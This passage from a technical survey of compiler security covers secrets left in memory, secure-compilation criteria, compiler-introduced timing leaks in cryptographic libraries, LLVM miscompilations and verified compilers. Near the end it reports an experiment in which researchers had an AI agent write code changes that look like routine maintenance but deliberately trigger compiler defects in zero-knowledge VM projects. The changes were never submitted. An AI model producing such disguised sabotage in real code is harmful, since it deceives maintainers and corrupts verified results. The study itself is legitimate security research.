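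Dead store elimination is the familiar case, but they show that other routine optimisations, such as inlining, can also leave secrets in memory. In their example, the function `getPWHash` reads a password into a local array and returns only a hash of it. A second function, `compute`, calls `getPWHash` and then does other work. Each function normally has its own stack frame, the block of memory that holds its local variables, and a developer who has audited `getPWHash` might treat its frame as a secure area. If the compiler inlines the call, the two frames merge, so the password array can last as long as `compute` runs. Functions that `compute` calls later might have overwritten the password without inlining, but their frames are now placed elsewhere in memory and may never do so.

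The other example is code motion, in which the compiler reorders instructions. The source assigns a secret only if the program is running with privileges:

```c
int secret = 0;
if (priv)
    secret = 0xFBADC0DE;
```

If the compiler expects `priv` to be true most of the time, it may produce the equivalent of this:

```c
int secret = 0xFBADC0DE;
if (!priv)
    secret = 0;
```

Both versions finish with the same value in `secret`, but in the second, an unprivileged run also holds the secret briefly. The example is a little artificial, because the secret is a constant in the program's own code, where anyone who can read all of the program's memory would find it anyway. The same reordering would matter more for a secret the program had to fetch. D'Silva and colleagues offer these as possibilities and did not measure how often real programs leak secrets this way.

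Time can be treated in the same framework. In an example from Abate and colleagues, a source trace records only inputs and outputs, while a target trace also records how many steps the run took. Let s₁ and s₂ be two source traces that differ only in a secret, so that a public user can't tell them apart. The compiled program may produce (s₁, 42) and (s₂, 43). Each matches its source trace apart from the extra number, so the compiler is correct, but an observer with a clock can now distinguish the secrets. What survives compilation is a weaker guarantee, noninterference against attackers who cannot measure time. (The next section covers leaks of this kind in cryptographic code.)

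In these examples, the compiled program keeps all the source program's behaviour, but it reveals more because it has an observable feature that the source semantics does not include. Xu and colleagues meant the same thing by an orthogonal specification.

### Proofs about a more realistic machine

D'Silva and colleagues propose keeping the existing proof methods but changing the machine those methods describe. They present a correctness proof as a game between a security analyst and a compiler writer. The analyst picks a run of the optimised program, up to a point where an attacker could observe something. The writer must answer with a run of the original program that yields the same observation. The two then swap programs. If the writer can always answer, no attacker limited to those observations can tell the programs apart.

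They play the game on a function with a dead store:

```c
int inc(int a) {
    int x = a + 1;
    return a + 1;
}
```

The optimiser removes the line that sets `x`. In the C standard's abstract machine, the caller sees only the returned value, which is the same in both versions, so the writer wins. In a model closer to an x86 processor, the old stack frame remains in memory after the return. The original leaves both `a` and `x` there, while the optimised version leaves only `a`. If the attacker can read that memory, the analyst wins, because the original never reaches a matching state.

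The same proof technique therefore accepts the optimisation on one machine and rejects it on the other. But in this example the optimised program leaves less in memory than the original. The analyst wins even though no secret has leaked, because any visible difference between the programs is enough to win the game. If the analyst can see all of memory, a great many harmless optimisations would fail. A practical version would need a convincing account of what attackers can observe, and D'Silva and colleagues list attacker models among their open problems.

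The modelling is also laborious, because somebody has to define what every C statement does to registers, flags and memory, and how long each instruction takes if timing matters. As a more immediate measure, they suggest two annotations for programmers. `secure` would forbid the compiler to change how data resides in memory within a region of code, and `lockstep` would make the compiled region follow the source step by step. These would at least let programmers state a requirement that C can't express. GCC's developers objected to calling a lost wipe a compiler bug because C has no way to express that requirement.

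### Full abstraction

A compiled program usually shares memory with libraries and other code, which may be able to do things that the source language forbids, such as reading a private variable. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cryptographic library whose source code cannot leak a server's private key. If the library is linked into a large C application with a buffer overflow, an attacker can exploit the overflow to read the key from memory.

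In *Protection in Programming-Language Translations*, Abadi (1998) judged translations by whether they protect a program from the surrounding code, called its context. Two programs are equivalent if no context can tell them apart, and a compiler is fully abstract if two source programs are equivalent exactly when their compiled versions are. For example, two copies of a program might differ only in the value of a private variable. If no source code can distinguish the copies, then no machine code can distinguish them after a fully abstract compilation. Abadi applied full abstraction to the translation of Java into bytecode and to the use of cryptography to implement private communication channels.

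Full abstraction is demanding because it covers every pair of equivalent programs, including pairs that differ in ways nobody wants to hide. For example, two programs might differ only in dead code. If a context in the target language can read the program's instructions, it can tell them apart, so the compiler is not fully abstract even though no data has leaked. To prevent this, a compiler may have to pad all programs to the same size and clear registers whenever control passes to the context. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* describes the task as hopeless if the context can measure time.

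Full abstraction is hard to prove even for small languages, and some simple-looking conjectures stayed open for decades. Abadi and, later, Kennedy found failures of full abstraction in the compilers for Java and C#. Developers fixed some of these failures and left others because the added security did not seem to justify the repair.

Despite the cost, full abstraction does not preserve some obvious security properties. Patrignani and Garg (2017), in *Secure compilation and hyperproperty preservation*, demonstrate this with deliberately simple compilers. In the first, every source program takes a boolean and returns true. The target language has only numbers, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false, and the compiler turns every program into this function:

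if x < 2 then 1 else 0

The compiled program returns 1 on the valid inputs 0 and 1, as it should, so the compiler is correct. The compiler is also fully abstract, because all the source programs are equivalent and all compile to the same program. But a target-language context can pass in 2, which doesn't represent a boolean, and the program then returns 0, or false. Compilation therefore doesn't preserve the source program's property of never outputting false.

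In the second example, each source program stores a secret boolean and returns true for every input except the tenth, for which it returns the secret. The compiled program does the same for valid inputs, but returns the secret immediately if it receives a number above 1. The compiler is still fully abstract because programs with different secrets were never equivalent, since their tenth outputs differ, and full abstraction doesn't limit how soon non-equivalent programs can reveal their difference.

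Patrignani and Garg still count a compiler that mishandles the input 2 as correct, because compiler correctness concerns only programs whose surroundings also have a counterpart in the source language, and no source program can send a 2. Their remedy, trace-preserving compilation, specifies how compiled code must respond to invalid inputs. They prove that it preserves all *safety hyperproperties*, those that a finite set of partial runs can refute, once each property is translated into the terms of the target language. The easiest way to achieve it is probably to have compiled code stop as soon as it receives an invalid input. Many compilers that researchers had already proved fully abstract do this, and Patrignani and Garg expect most of them to meet the new criterion too.

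### Choosing which properties to preserve

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* defines secure compilation in terms of properties instead of program equivalence. A source program *robustly* satisfies a property if the property holds in every source context. A compiler robustly preserves a class of properties if, whenever a source program robustly satisfies a property in the class, the compiled program satisfies that property in every target context. The strength of this criterion depends on the class.

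Proving any of these criteria requires showing that every attack by a target context was already possible in the source language, usually by constructing a source context that carries out the same attack. The criteria differ in how much that one source context has to reproduce. In *Robust Hyperproperty Preservation for Secure Compilation*, Garg, Hriţcu and colleagues (2017) had earlier attributed this difference to the order of the quantifiers. Trace properties allow a separate source context for each trace, while hyperproperties require a single context that reproduces all the traces.

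| Class preserved | Example | What the compiler must protect from the context | What one source context must reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety properties | The program never makes a dangerous system call | The integrity of the program's data | The beginning of one run |
| All trace properties | The program eventually answers every request | The integrity of its data | One complete run |
| Safety hyperproperties | Noninterference between two runs that both finish | Also the secrecy of its data | The beginnings of several runs |
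| All hyperproperties | A limit on mean response time | Also the secrecy of its data | Exactly the program's full set of runs |
| Relations between programs | One program is faster than another | Also the secrecy of its code | The full set of runs, for every program at once |

The big increase in protection comes from preserving safety hyperproperties as well as trace properties. Suppose a target context reads a private variable and sends its value to the program. A source context without access to the variable can reproduce that one run if it contains a lucky guess at the value. Noninterference compares two runs with different secrets, and no fixed guess is right in both. A compiler can therefore preserve every trace property while letting surrounding code read all of a program's private data.

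The criterion for all hyperproperties also rules out the leaky refinement with the secret bit, but only by forbidding refinement. The compiled program must have exactly the traces that the source program has in some context, so the compiler can't replace an unpredictable scheduler with a fixed one. Few compiler writers would accept that restriction. For most purposes, the safety hyperproperties look like the better target because they include the usual forms of noninterference and let the compiler drop behaviours.

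None of these criteria would have protected Howard's password without a more detailed model of the machine. The 2018 framework assumes that source and target traces record the same events, and leftover memory is not an event in C. The 2019 paper by Abate and colleagues extends the criteria to source and target traces that record different events, but someone still has to decide what the target traces record.

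*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* proves that the strongest criterion is achievable for a translation between two simple languages, one that checks types before a program runs and one that checks them during the run. For realistic languages, even the weakest criterion, robust preservation of safety, remains difficult to enforce efficiently. The paper suggests that where the context can measure time, a restricted form of noninterference might be the best achievable.

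### What compilers can guarantee so far

Barthe reports that many of these definitions have machine-checked versions, but that relatively few formal developments deal with hyperproperties at all. Progress has come mostly from work on one kind of leak in one compiler. Researchers have proved that the compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, and a slightly modified CompCert preserve protections against certain timing leaks.

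Arranz-Olmos and colleagues have since extended the Jasmin compiler to insert code that overwrites the stack before a sensitive computation returns. The wipe therefore no longer depends on a line in the source that an optimiser might delete. The guarantee holds against an attacker who sees the contents of the stack at the moment of return, roughly the threat Howard's memset call was meant to address. However, it applies to Jasmin programs, and Howard's function was not written in Jasmin.

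## Timing leaks that compilers add to cryptographic code

Compiler correctness does not cover running time, so a correctly compiled program may run longer for one secret than for another. An attacker who can time the program may be able to work out the secret.

Secrets usually affect running time through branches or memory addresses. If a program branches on a secret bit, one side may take more work. Even if both sides take the same work, the running time can still vary, because the processor predicts which way each branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. If a program uses a secret to choose a memory address, the access time depends on whether the data at that address is already in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

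A single timing measurement reveals little, but attackers can often repeat the operation until the noise averages out. Trail of Bits' *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, a security company's proposal to LLVM's developers, covers attackers who measure over a network and those who can measure more precisely by running their own program on the same machine.

Constant-time code is code whose branches and memory addresses do not depend on secret values. Write L(P, p, s) for the sequence of branches and addresses when program P runs on public input p and secret s. P is constant-time if, for every p and every two secrets s and s′,

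L(P, p, s) = L(P, p, s′)

The running time of constant-time code may vary with public data, such as the length of a message. Some programmers who write such code avoid instructions that take longer for some operands than for others, as division does on some processors.

### From a mask back to a branch

Cryptographic code often has to choose between two values according to a secret bit. This example is adapted from Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, a study from ETH Zurich:

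```c
uint32_t choose(uint32_t bit, uint32_t x, uint32_t y) {
    if (bit == 1) {
        return x;
    }
    return y;
}
```

The function branches on the secret. The constant-time version uses arithmetic instead, assuming that `bit` is 0 or 1:

```c
uint32_t choose_ct(uint32_t bit, uint32_t x, uint32_t y) {
    uint32_t mask = -bit;
    return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
}
```

The mask is all ones if `bit` is 1 and all zeros if `bit` is 0. Suppose x = 1100 and y = 1010. With a mask of 1111, `x & mask` is 1100 and `y & ~mask` is 0000, so the result is 1100, or x. With a mask of 0000, the two parts are 0000 and 1010, so the result is y. The program performs the same operations in both cases.

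Trail of Bits describes how LLVM can undo this. The formula means "x if the bit is set, otherwise y", so an early optimisation pass called InstCombine replaces it with `select`, a single instruction in LLVM's intermediate representation. For a 64-bit x86 processor, LLVM then translates `select` into a conditional move, which either copies a value or does nothing, without branching. The code is still constant-time, but a later pass, x86-cmov-conversion, may replace the conditional move with a conditional jump.

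That last change can make a program faster, because the processor can predict the outcome of a jump and continue without waiting for it. According to *Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025), LLVM makes the change only in innermost loops and only if it estimates that the processor will predict well. Neither C nor the intermediate representation can express that the bit is secret, so LLVM cannot take this into account. Some processors, such as older 32-bit x86 chips, have no conditional move, so LLVM may go directly from `select` to a branch.

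A constant-time table lookup hides which entry it selects by reading every entry and masking out all but one. Trail of Bits compiled such a function with Clang 20.1.0 at `-O1`, a low optimisation level. The compiled loop compares each position with the secret index and reads the table only when they match. The function still returns the right entry, but both a branch and a memory address now depend on the secret.

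### Testing eight cryptographic libraries

Schneider and colleagues looked for such changes in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six processor architectures at seven optimisation levels, using nine versions of GCC and 13 or 14 of LLVM (the paper gives both numbers). This produced 6,608 compiled programs, or binaries, most of which contain several algorithms. They counted each test of one algorithm in one binary as an experiment, and ran 44,604 experiments in total.

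For each experiment, they ran the algorithm eight times in an emulator, which imitates a processor in software, and recorded which branches it took and which memory addresses it accessed. They changed the secret key between runs but kept the random numbers and the message the same, so any difference between two recordings had to come from the key. In effect, they searched for two secrets that violate the equation above.

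A difference found this way is strong evidence of a leak. Schneider and colleagues checked many reports by hand and found no false positives. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that there is none, because eight runs can miss a rare case. Fixing the random numbers also hides leaks of a nonce, a number that an algorithm uses only once and that can compromise the key if disclosed.

The researchers found that both compilers introduced secret-dependent operations on every architecture and at every optimisation level. The 64-bit x86 and Arm processors were less affected than the others, probably because library developers pay more attention to them. The researchers notified the developers of BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, HACL\* and Libsodium. Their reports also covered mistakes in the libraries' own source code, so a compiler may not have been at fault in all five. All the developers acknowledged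 the findings, and two had supplied fixes by publication.

HACL\* is on the list even though its developers had formally verified that its source code contains no secret-dependent branches or addresses. Their proof was sound, but it did not cover the code that a compiler generates from that source. The study's appendix includes a function, `cmovznz4`, that chooses between two numbers, each four machine words long, using a routine from F\*, the language in which HACL\* is written and verified. The source reads all eight words and masks out four. When Trail of Bits compiled it for a RISC-V processor, Clang produced code that branches on the secret to decide which number to read, and reads only that number's four words.

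A secret-dependent operation may reveal a whole key, a single bit, or nothing an attacker can use. Whether attackers can exploit it depends largely on how precisely they can measure it and how often they can repeat it. Someone must also be running the affected library on the affected processor, built with a compiler version that introduces the leak. Schneider and colleagues ignored severity because attacks improve and because constant-time programming is supposed to remove all such operations. That is a sensible standard for judging whether constant-time programming works, but it doesn't show how many keys are at risk.

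### Which optimisations cause the leaks

Geimer and Maurice wanted to know which compiler passes caused the leaks and whether developers could switch them off. They used LLVM 12 and 18 and GCC 9 and 13 to compile the same functions from the BearSSL and MbedTLS libraries, along with small examples that compilers were known to break. They ran each binary with 16 random secrets and traced every leak to a line of source code so that they could match leaks across binaries whose machine code differed.

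Most of the leaks have been attributed to a small set of compiler passes, which often interact. Loop unswitching moves a condition that stays the same throughout a loop outside the loop and makes a copy of the loop for each outcome. If the condition depends on a secret, the program now branches on the secret to choose a copy. In GCC, path splitting duplicates the end of a loop body on both sides of an if-else statement to save a jump, and jump threading merges jumps whose conditions overlap. All three passes broke small test functions in GCC at `-O3`. At `-Os`, which aims for small programs, only jump threading did, because GCC turns off the other two when they might increase code size.

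LLVM 18 also introduced leaks in BearSSL's code for RSA and ECDSA, two widely used public-key algorithms, that were absent with LLVM 12. In both cases the compiler broke a constant-time table lookup, exposing an index that might let an attacker recover key material. Geimer and Maurice confirmed that newer LLVM versions tend to break more binaries, but each new version added only a few leaks.

They propose disabling selected compiler passes with flags, some of them undocumented. This removed every compiler-introduced leak from the tested functions whose source was constant-time, with what they describe as a minimal slowdown. Developers can adopt the fix immediately because it requires no changes to the source code or the compiler.

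The result applies to the compilers and processors tested. The detection tool supports only 64-bit x86 binaries, on which simple selection functions remained constant-time after compilation. Earlier work had shown compilers adding timing leaks to some of the same functions on 32-bit x86. A future compiler could also add a pass that the flags do not cover. Trail of Bits objects that disabling core optimisations is usually impractical, because cryptographic operations tend to be mixed with code that benefits from those optimisations. This seems less of a problem for a library that keeps its cryptography in separate files, since developers can set flags for each file.

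### A selection that LLVM must not optimise

Trail of Bits proposes to let programmers mark individual selections instead:

```c
result = __builtin_ct_select(cond, a, b);
```

Clang would translate this into `llvm.ct.select`, a new operation in the intermediate representation. Passes that rewrite an ordinary `select` would leave it alone. Akshay K (2026) explained in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering* that the developers protect it in later stages by disabling several simplifications that might remove it or combine it with other operations. LLVM replaces it with real instructions only near the end of compilation and bundles them so that later passes don't alter the sequence. On 64-bit x86 and Arm, LLVM uses a conditional move or its equivalent, and elsewhere it uses a mask.

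The developers originally planned for compilation to fail on any processor they did not yet support. They later preferred to fall back to masks automatically, though they conceded that LLVM might still turn some masks into branches on targets such as RISC-V. Failing would be safer, because a programmer who sees an error can write an alternative but may never notice a branch that the compiler adds silently.

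Eli Friedman, an LLVM developer, raised the most basic objection. The proposal protects the selection but does not model what it means to use a secret value, so the compiler could still introduce a leak in the surrounding instructions. Friedman wanted a new type for secret values that permitted only certain operations. He thought suppressing one or two optimisations would probably solve 99% of the problems, but doubted that cryptographers would be satisfied with that. Another participant replied that cryptographers currently put up with all of the problems and would be "thrilled with 99% of them solved". Three months after the proposal, Friedman (2025), in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, remained "generally skeptical of this approach".

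Simon Tatham, who maintains the PuTTY remote-login program, also favoured marking data as secret, because the compiler could then reject code that branched on a secret by mistake. Trail of Bits agrees that this would be useful but considers it a much larger project, since it would change the C language. Another participant pointed out that secret types would still need a selection operation, so the work of adding one would not be wasted.

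There was also disagreement about whether LLVM needs a new operation. Häuser (2026), in the discussion of the `llvm.ct.select` patch, asked why the developers did not attach a "secret" label to existing instructions, which would avoid duplicating safe optimisations for the new operation. However, LLVM's passes may discard such labels, which would silently remove the protection. Arsenault (2026) pointed out in the same discussion that the flags Häuser had in mind as a model can be dropped too. Tatham suggested labelling ordinary code "not secret" instead, so that losing a label would only make the code slower. Akshay K found the idea interesting but worried that it would complicate optimisation.

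An older proposal, *[RFC] Constant Time Execution Guarantees in LLVM*, would have let programmers mark a whole function for constant-time execution. Its author came to favour dedicated operations after studying OpenSSL and BoringSSL code. One of the leads of RustCrypto, a collection of cryptographic libraries, also preferred them, because most functions mix secret values with public ones that don't need the slower constant-time treatment.

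Some Arm processors have a mode called data-independent timing, in which certain instructions take equally long for all operands. Tatham (2025) noted in the patch discussion that even a correctly compiled selection may run in constant time only if that mode is on. Trail of Bits leaves it to the programmer to turn the mode on. The proposal also does not address division or cache leaks already present in the source code.

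### Whether LLVM has adopted it

Reports in November 2025 gave the impression that LLVM already included the feature. Willison (2025), in *25th November 2025*, quoted Trail of Bits' announcement that it had developed constant-time support "for LLVM 21", and Privacy Guides' *Trail of Bits Adds Constant Time Support to LLVM, Bolstering Encryption Security* (2025) reported it as added. Trail of Bits took the announcement down. The corrected version, *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code*, describes the changes as "under review". (It still gives the scope of "Breaking Bad" as 19 libraries and five compilers, instead of eight and two.)

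The mailing lists show slow progress. On 11 February 2026, Pilgrim (2026) requested changes to the core patch because it no longer merged cleanly. The same day, Akshay K's commit *64a238* added documentation to a developer's own branch, not LLVM's main one. In May, Arsenault was still asking for a missing test in the Clang patch. On 22 May, Alexandre (2026), in *Native ct.select support for ARM64*, posted a revised Arm patch that still included the code adding the builtin to Clang. In an automated test run that day, 88,045 tests passed and only the builtin's own test failed.

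The feature does not appear in LLVM's release notes for version 23.1.0, in the accompanying *Clang Release Notes*, or among the new builtins in the draft notes for version 24, *Clang (In-Progress) Release Notes*. Such lists are not exhaustive, but Friedman had specifically asked for a release note, so the omission is fairly good evidence that the Clang builtin has not been merged. The status of the underlying `llvm.ct.select` operation is less certain, though there is no record that it has been merged either. Programmers can check whether their compiler has the builtin with `__has_builtin(__builtin_ct_select)`.

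### Assembly and verified compilers

For now, many developers write the critical operations in assembly language. RustCrypto uses short pieces of assembly to force a conditional move on x86 and its equivalent on Arm. On other processors, it uses a portable version without that guarantee. A general weakness of this method is that each architecture needs its own code and expert review, and in practice only the popular ones get both. A compiler may also still optimise assembly embedded in C code. Geimer and Maurice mention one from Sun that did so, treating the assembly as a template.

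A compiler proved to preserve constant time offers a much stronger guarantee. If a source program P leaks the same information for any two secrets, so that L(P, p, s) = L(P, p, s′), then the compiled program must do so too. The compiler may still add or remove branches, provided the resulting sequence of branches does not depend on secrets. The Jasmin compiler and a modified version of CompCert have proofs of this kind. The proof for HACL\*, by contrast, covered only the source code, which GCC or LLVM then compiled.

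Few projects use these compilers. Adopting a language like Jasmin means rewriting large parts of a library, and CompCert can be hard to fit into an existing build system. Schneider and colleagues note that specialised compilers also support few processor architectures and may need expert annotations, so Linux distributions build their cryptographic libraries with GCC or LLVM. Some cryptographic languages produce LLVM code, which then goes through the same late optimisations as C. The stronger guarantee may justify the rewriting for a small, stable routine on a common processor. For a large library that has to run on many kinds of processor, the flags offer no proof but are the easiest improvement available today.

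Proofs of this kind also cover only the leaks that L records. A participant in the LLVM discussion gave the example of prefetchers in some Apple chips, which look in memory for values that resemble addresses and fetch the data at those addresses in advance. They can act on secret data when a program reads public data stored nearby, even if the program's branches and addresses never depend on the secret.

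## Compiler defects that produce wrong programs

The compiler that deleted Howard's password wipe followed the rules of C, but a compiler can also break its language's rules. In a miscompilation, a compiler defect gives the compiled program a behaviour that the source program does not allow. In the refinement notation, C(P) has a trace outside T(P). Pradhan and colleagues recorded such a defect in Clang, which omitted a bounds check that the user had requested. Compilers for neural networks have such defects too.

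Compiler developers accept that a miscompilation of a correct program is their bug, so there is much less argument about who should repair it. But programmers are in a weaker position, because knowing the rules of C doesn't protect them from a compiler that breaks those rules.

Compiler defects that produce wrong programs, called miscompilations, are fairly common. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) count at least 124 that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026 and that could plausibly affect programs in Rust, whose compiler relies on LLVM. Miscompilations are harder to notice than defects that crash the compiler, because the program builds without errors and misbehaves only when it runs.

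### LLVM issue 114181

InstCombine, the LLVM pass that turned constant-time masks into `select`, also rewrites subtractions. The example below simplifies a test from Zheng (2024), in *[InstCombine] Drop nsw in negation of select*, the patch that fixed the defect. The numbers are signed 8-bit integers (−128 to 127), and `c` is true or false.

```
t = 0 - x        [no overflow]
s = c ? t : x
r = y - s
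```

The second line picks `t` if `c` is true and `x` otherwise. The note in brackets stands for LLVM's `nsw` ("no signed wrap") flag, which tells later passes that this subtraction does not overflow. If it does overflow, the result is poison, a value that LLVM treats as meaningless. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that poison spreads to every computation that depends on it, and that a program which branches on it has undefined behaviour. Poison is harmless if the program never uses it.

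LLVM replaced the last subtraction with an addition by swapping the two choices in the second line:

```
t = 0 - x        [no overflow]
s = c ? x : t
r = s + y
```

The algebra is right, since both versions give y + x when `c` is true and y − x when it is false. But suppose x = −128, y = 5 and `c` is false. In the original, `t` should be 128, which does not fit in a signed 8-bit integer, so `t` is poison. The second line ignores `t` and picks `x`. The last line computes 5 − (−128) = 133, which wraps to −123, a legitimate result because that subtraction has no flag. In the rewritten version, the second line picks `t`, so `r` is poison and later passes may treat it as any value.

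Zheng's patch keeps the swap and drops the flag. The first line then wraps to −128, and adding 5 gives −123 again.

The defect affects only one of the 512 possible input combinations (x = −128 with `c` false), so tests could easily miss it. The consequences depend on what the program does with `r`. Tan and colleagues modified a photo editor for their study, and the defect made it certify that it had darkened a photo when it had left the pixels unchanged.

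LLVM's developers had already repaired the same rewrite once that year. In April, Popov (2024), in *[InstCombine] Fix miscompile in negation of select*, found that swapping the choices was invalid if one of them contained more poison than the other. In October, *[InstCombine] `nsw` flag should be dropped in Negator* reported the flag problem, followed later that month by issue 114181, *[InstCombine] Wrong negation of vector selection with a poison value*. Zheng's patch closed both reports on 8 November, about three weeks after the first was filed. Projects that stay on a fixed compiler version don't get such repairs, and Tan and colleagues name one widely used set of tools that ships LLVM 19.1.1, which still has the defect.

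### Testing with random programs

Csmith, which Yang and colleagues published in 2011, finds miscompilations by generating random C programs. Each program does arbitrary calculations and prints a checksum of its variables. A tester builds it with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels, and compares the checksums. If one build's checksum differs from the rest, the compiler probably miscompiled it, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. The generator has to avoid undefined behaviour, because otherwise two correct compilers could produce different checksums.

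This method cannot detect a mistake that all the compilers share. It also finds defects using programs that no person would write, so it is unclear how many of the defects matter. Rustlantis, a similar generator for Rust, writes programs directly in the compiler's intermediate representation, which bypasses some of the checks that Rust source must pass. Tan and colleagues dropped eight known defects from their study because nobody had a Rust program that triggered them. Rustlantis had found most of those eight.

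### Checking one translation at a time

Another approach, translation validation, compares the code before and after a particular optimisation and tries to prove that the second version refines the first. LLVM's developers use a tool called Alive2 to vet proposed optimisations in this way. Liao and colleagues give its definition of refinement, which has three conditions that must hold for every input:

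- If the original has immediate undefined behaviour, such as a division by zero, the new version may do anything.
- If the original returns poison, the new version may return any value or poison, but it must not have immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the original returns a well-defined value, the new version must return the same value, again without immediate undefined behaviour.

The rewrite in issue 114181 violates the third condition because it returns poison where the original returned −123. Alive2 translates both versions into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for an input that violates a condition.

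A report in LLVM's bug tracker shows that a rewrite from one of LLVM's own tests failed a check. The original code shifted an undefined value to the right, filled the space on the left with zeros, and then flipped every bit, so the leftmost bits were always ones. The replacement filled the space with copies of the leftmost bit, which could be zero, so it could produce values that the original could not.

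Alive2's solver may run out of time on long or complicated code. Alive2 checks an optimisation for one integer size at a time, so a proof for 8-bit integers does not cover 64-bit ones. It also unrolls loops only up to a fixed number of iterations and does not check later ones.

Liao and colleagues built Trivet to get past these limits. A language model writes either a proof that the optimisation is valid or a counterexample, and the proof assistant Lean checks the result, so nobody has to trust the model. Trivet settled 147 of 148 optimisations, half of which were invalid, and the one it failed to settle was invalid. It proved all 30 of the valid ones with a fixed integer size and no loops, while Alive2 proved 20. However, Trivet handles only a restricted class of loops and does not support LLVM's older `undef` values, the kind in the bug report above. Both tools also check only changes made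 within LLVM's intermediate representation, so they don't cover the steps that produce it from source code or turn it into machine code.

### What CompCert's proof covers

A verified compiler comes with a proof that holds for every program it compiles. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification because the project showed that such a proof was possible for a realistic, optimising C compiler.

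CompCert's main proof covers the translation from a syntax tree, a structured representation of the C program, to a similar representation of assembly code, including all the optimisations. A separate proof shows that the parser follows CompCert's grammar of C. The preprocessor, which expands macros and included files, and the type-checking step that builds the syntax tree have no proof. The main proof also does not cover the printing of assembly text or the assembler and linker that turn that text into an executable file. Users also have to trust the proof checker and CompCert's definitions of C and of the processor's instructions.

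When Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith, the wrong code they found came from its unproved parts. In the other compilers they tested, they also found errors in the optimiser. This is good evidence that the proof prevents errors in the parts it covers, and that the parts it leaves out can still produce wrong code in practice.

Proving a compiler correct takes a lot of work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Tan and colleagues explain that Rust programmers can't simply switch to a verified compiler because none accepts Rust, which does not yet have a complete formal definition. Verified compilers also optimise less well than LLVM, and each new kind of processor needs its own proved code generator.

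### Accidental and deliberate miscompilation

A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) lets one party prove to others that a program ran correctly, so they don't have to run it themselves. A developer writes the program, usually in Rust, and an ordinary compiler translates it into machine code, most often for a processor design called RISC-V. The prover runs that code in the virtual machine and generates a proof. The verifier checks the proof against the program's public output and an identifier of the machine code. Neither step uses the source code, so if the compiler miscompiled the program, the prover can generate a valid proof of a wrong result. Blockchains are the main users, and according to Tan and colleagues, one zkVM, SP1, secures more than $17 billion.

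Tan and colleagues collected 88 known miscompilations, each with a Rust program that triggers it. They compiled each program twice, once with the defective compiler and once with the same compiler after the fix. On the zkVM SP1, 48 of the defects produced a wrong output, and 46 did on Jolt, another zkVM. They did not count another nine that made the program crash, hang or run out of memory on SP1. If failures are defined by their impact, these losses of availability also count, and the total on SP1 is 57.

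Most of the remaining testable defects had no effect because they depend on something SP1's target lacks, such as vector instructions. In two cases the faulty code read an invalid address, which would cause a crash on an ordinary computer. The address was readable in SP1, as it was on david_albert's chip, but this time the program still produced the right output.

The 48 wrong outputs show that zkVMs inherit their compilers' defects, but not how often real programs run into them, because the trigger programs exist to expose the defects. For 36 of the 60 defects taken from LLVM's records, the researchers had to remove the fix from a recent compiler, so the count also doesn't show which defects any particular release contains.

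To measure accidental damage, the researchers took 13 programs from ten popular SP1 projects and tried to build each one with and without each of the 48 defects. Of the 624 combinations, 552 built. In 447 of these, the two builds were byte-identical, so the defect cannot affect the program on any input. In nine more, only the layout of code and data differed. In the other 96, the instructions differed, but the two builds gave the same output on every input the researchers tried.

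The evidence from those 96 is weaker. The researchers ran each program on between 1 and 83 inputs and did no fuzzing. They have a plausible explanation for the differences, at least for the LLVM defects, which is that a fix often turns off an optimisation for a broad class of code when only a little of that code was ever miscompiled.

Marcozzi and colleagues found much the same in 2019 for Debian, a Linux distribution, when they built its packages with faulty and repaired versions of Clang and compared the results. According to Tan and colleagues' summary of the study, most fixes left most packages unchanged, and the defects rarely altered a package's behaviour. Debian's packages also come with tests that researchers can run, which programs for zkVMs mostly lack. The agreement between the studies is reassuring about accidental failures, but the later study copied the earlier one's method,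 and both covered only known defects.

The results were different when Tan and colleagues set out to trigger defects. They had an AI agent propose changes to programs from 20 SP1 projects. Each change had to leave the source code correct and look like ordinary maintenance. The agent tried 366 pairs of a project and a defect, and triggered the defect in 12 of them, across 11 projects. The typical cost was about $40 per project. In four of the 12 cases, the program produced a wrong output, and one of these programs was an Ethereum client that rejected a valid block. In the other eight, the program failed on a valid input, so nobody could have proved the correct result.

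The agent succeeded in 12 of 366 attempts, or about 3%. Excluding the 117 failed attempts in which no suitable compiler could build the program, the success rate is nearly 5%. The twelve successes are not independent discoveries, because seven used the same defect and the agent could read reports of its earlier attempts. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not submit any of the changes. A real maintainer might have rejected some of them.

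Some compiler defects affect a program only if it contains a rare pattern of code. Few programs contain such a pattern by chance, so most existing programs are probably unharmed. But an attacker can add the pattern deliberately, so its rarity is a poor reason to leave a known defect in a compiler that builds code from outside contributors.

Switching off optimisation is not a realistic defence for zkVMs, because proofs take more computation as the program executes more instructions. Tan and colleagues recommend that developers track the known defects in their compiler and build each proposed change a second time with a compiler that has the recent fixes. Most fixes leave most programs byte-identical, so differences between the two builds would be rare enough to investigate. They also think translation validation would suit these programs, which developers seldom rebuild.

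### Proofs about source code and proofs about binaries

A proof about source code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translated the source correctly. A verified compiler comes with a proof that it does, though that proof may not cover every part of the compiler. With any other compiler, people have to trust the translation. A proof about the source would not have caught any of the 12 changes, because the source was correct in each case.

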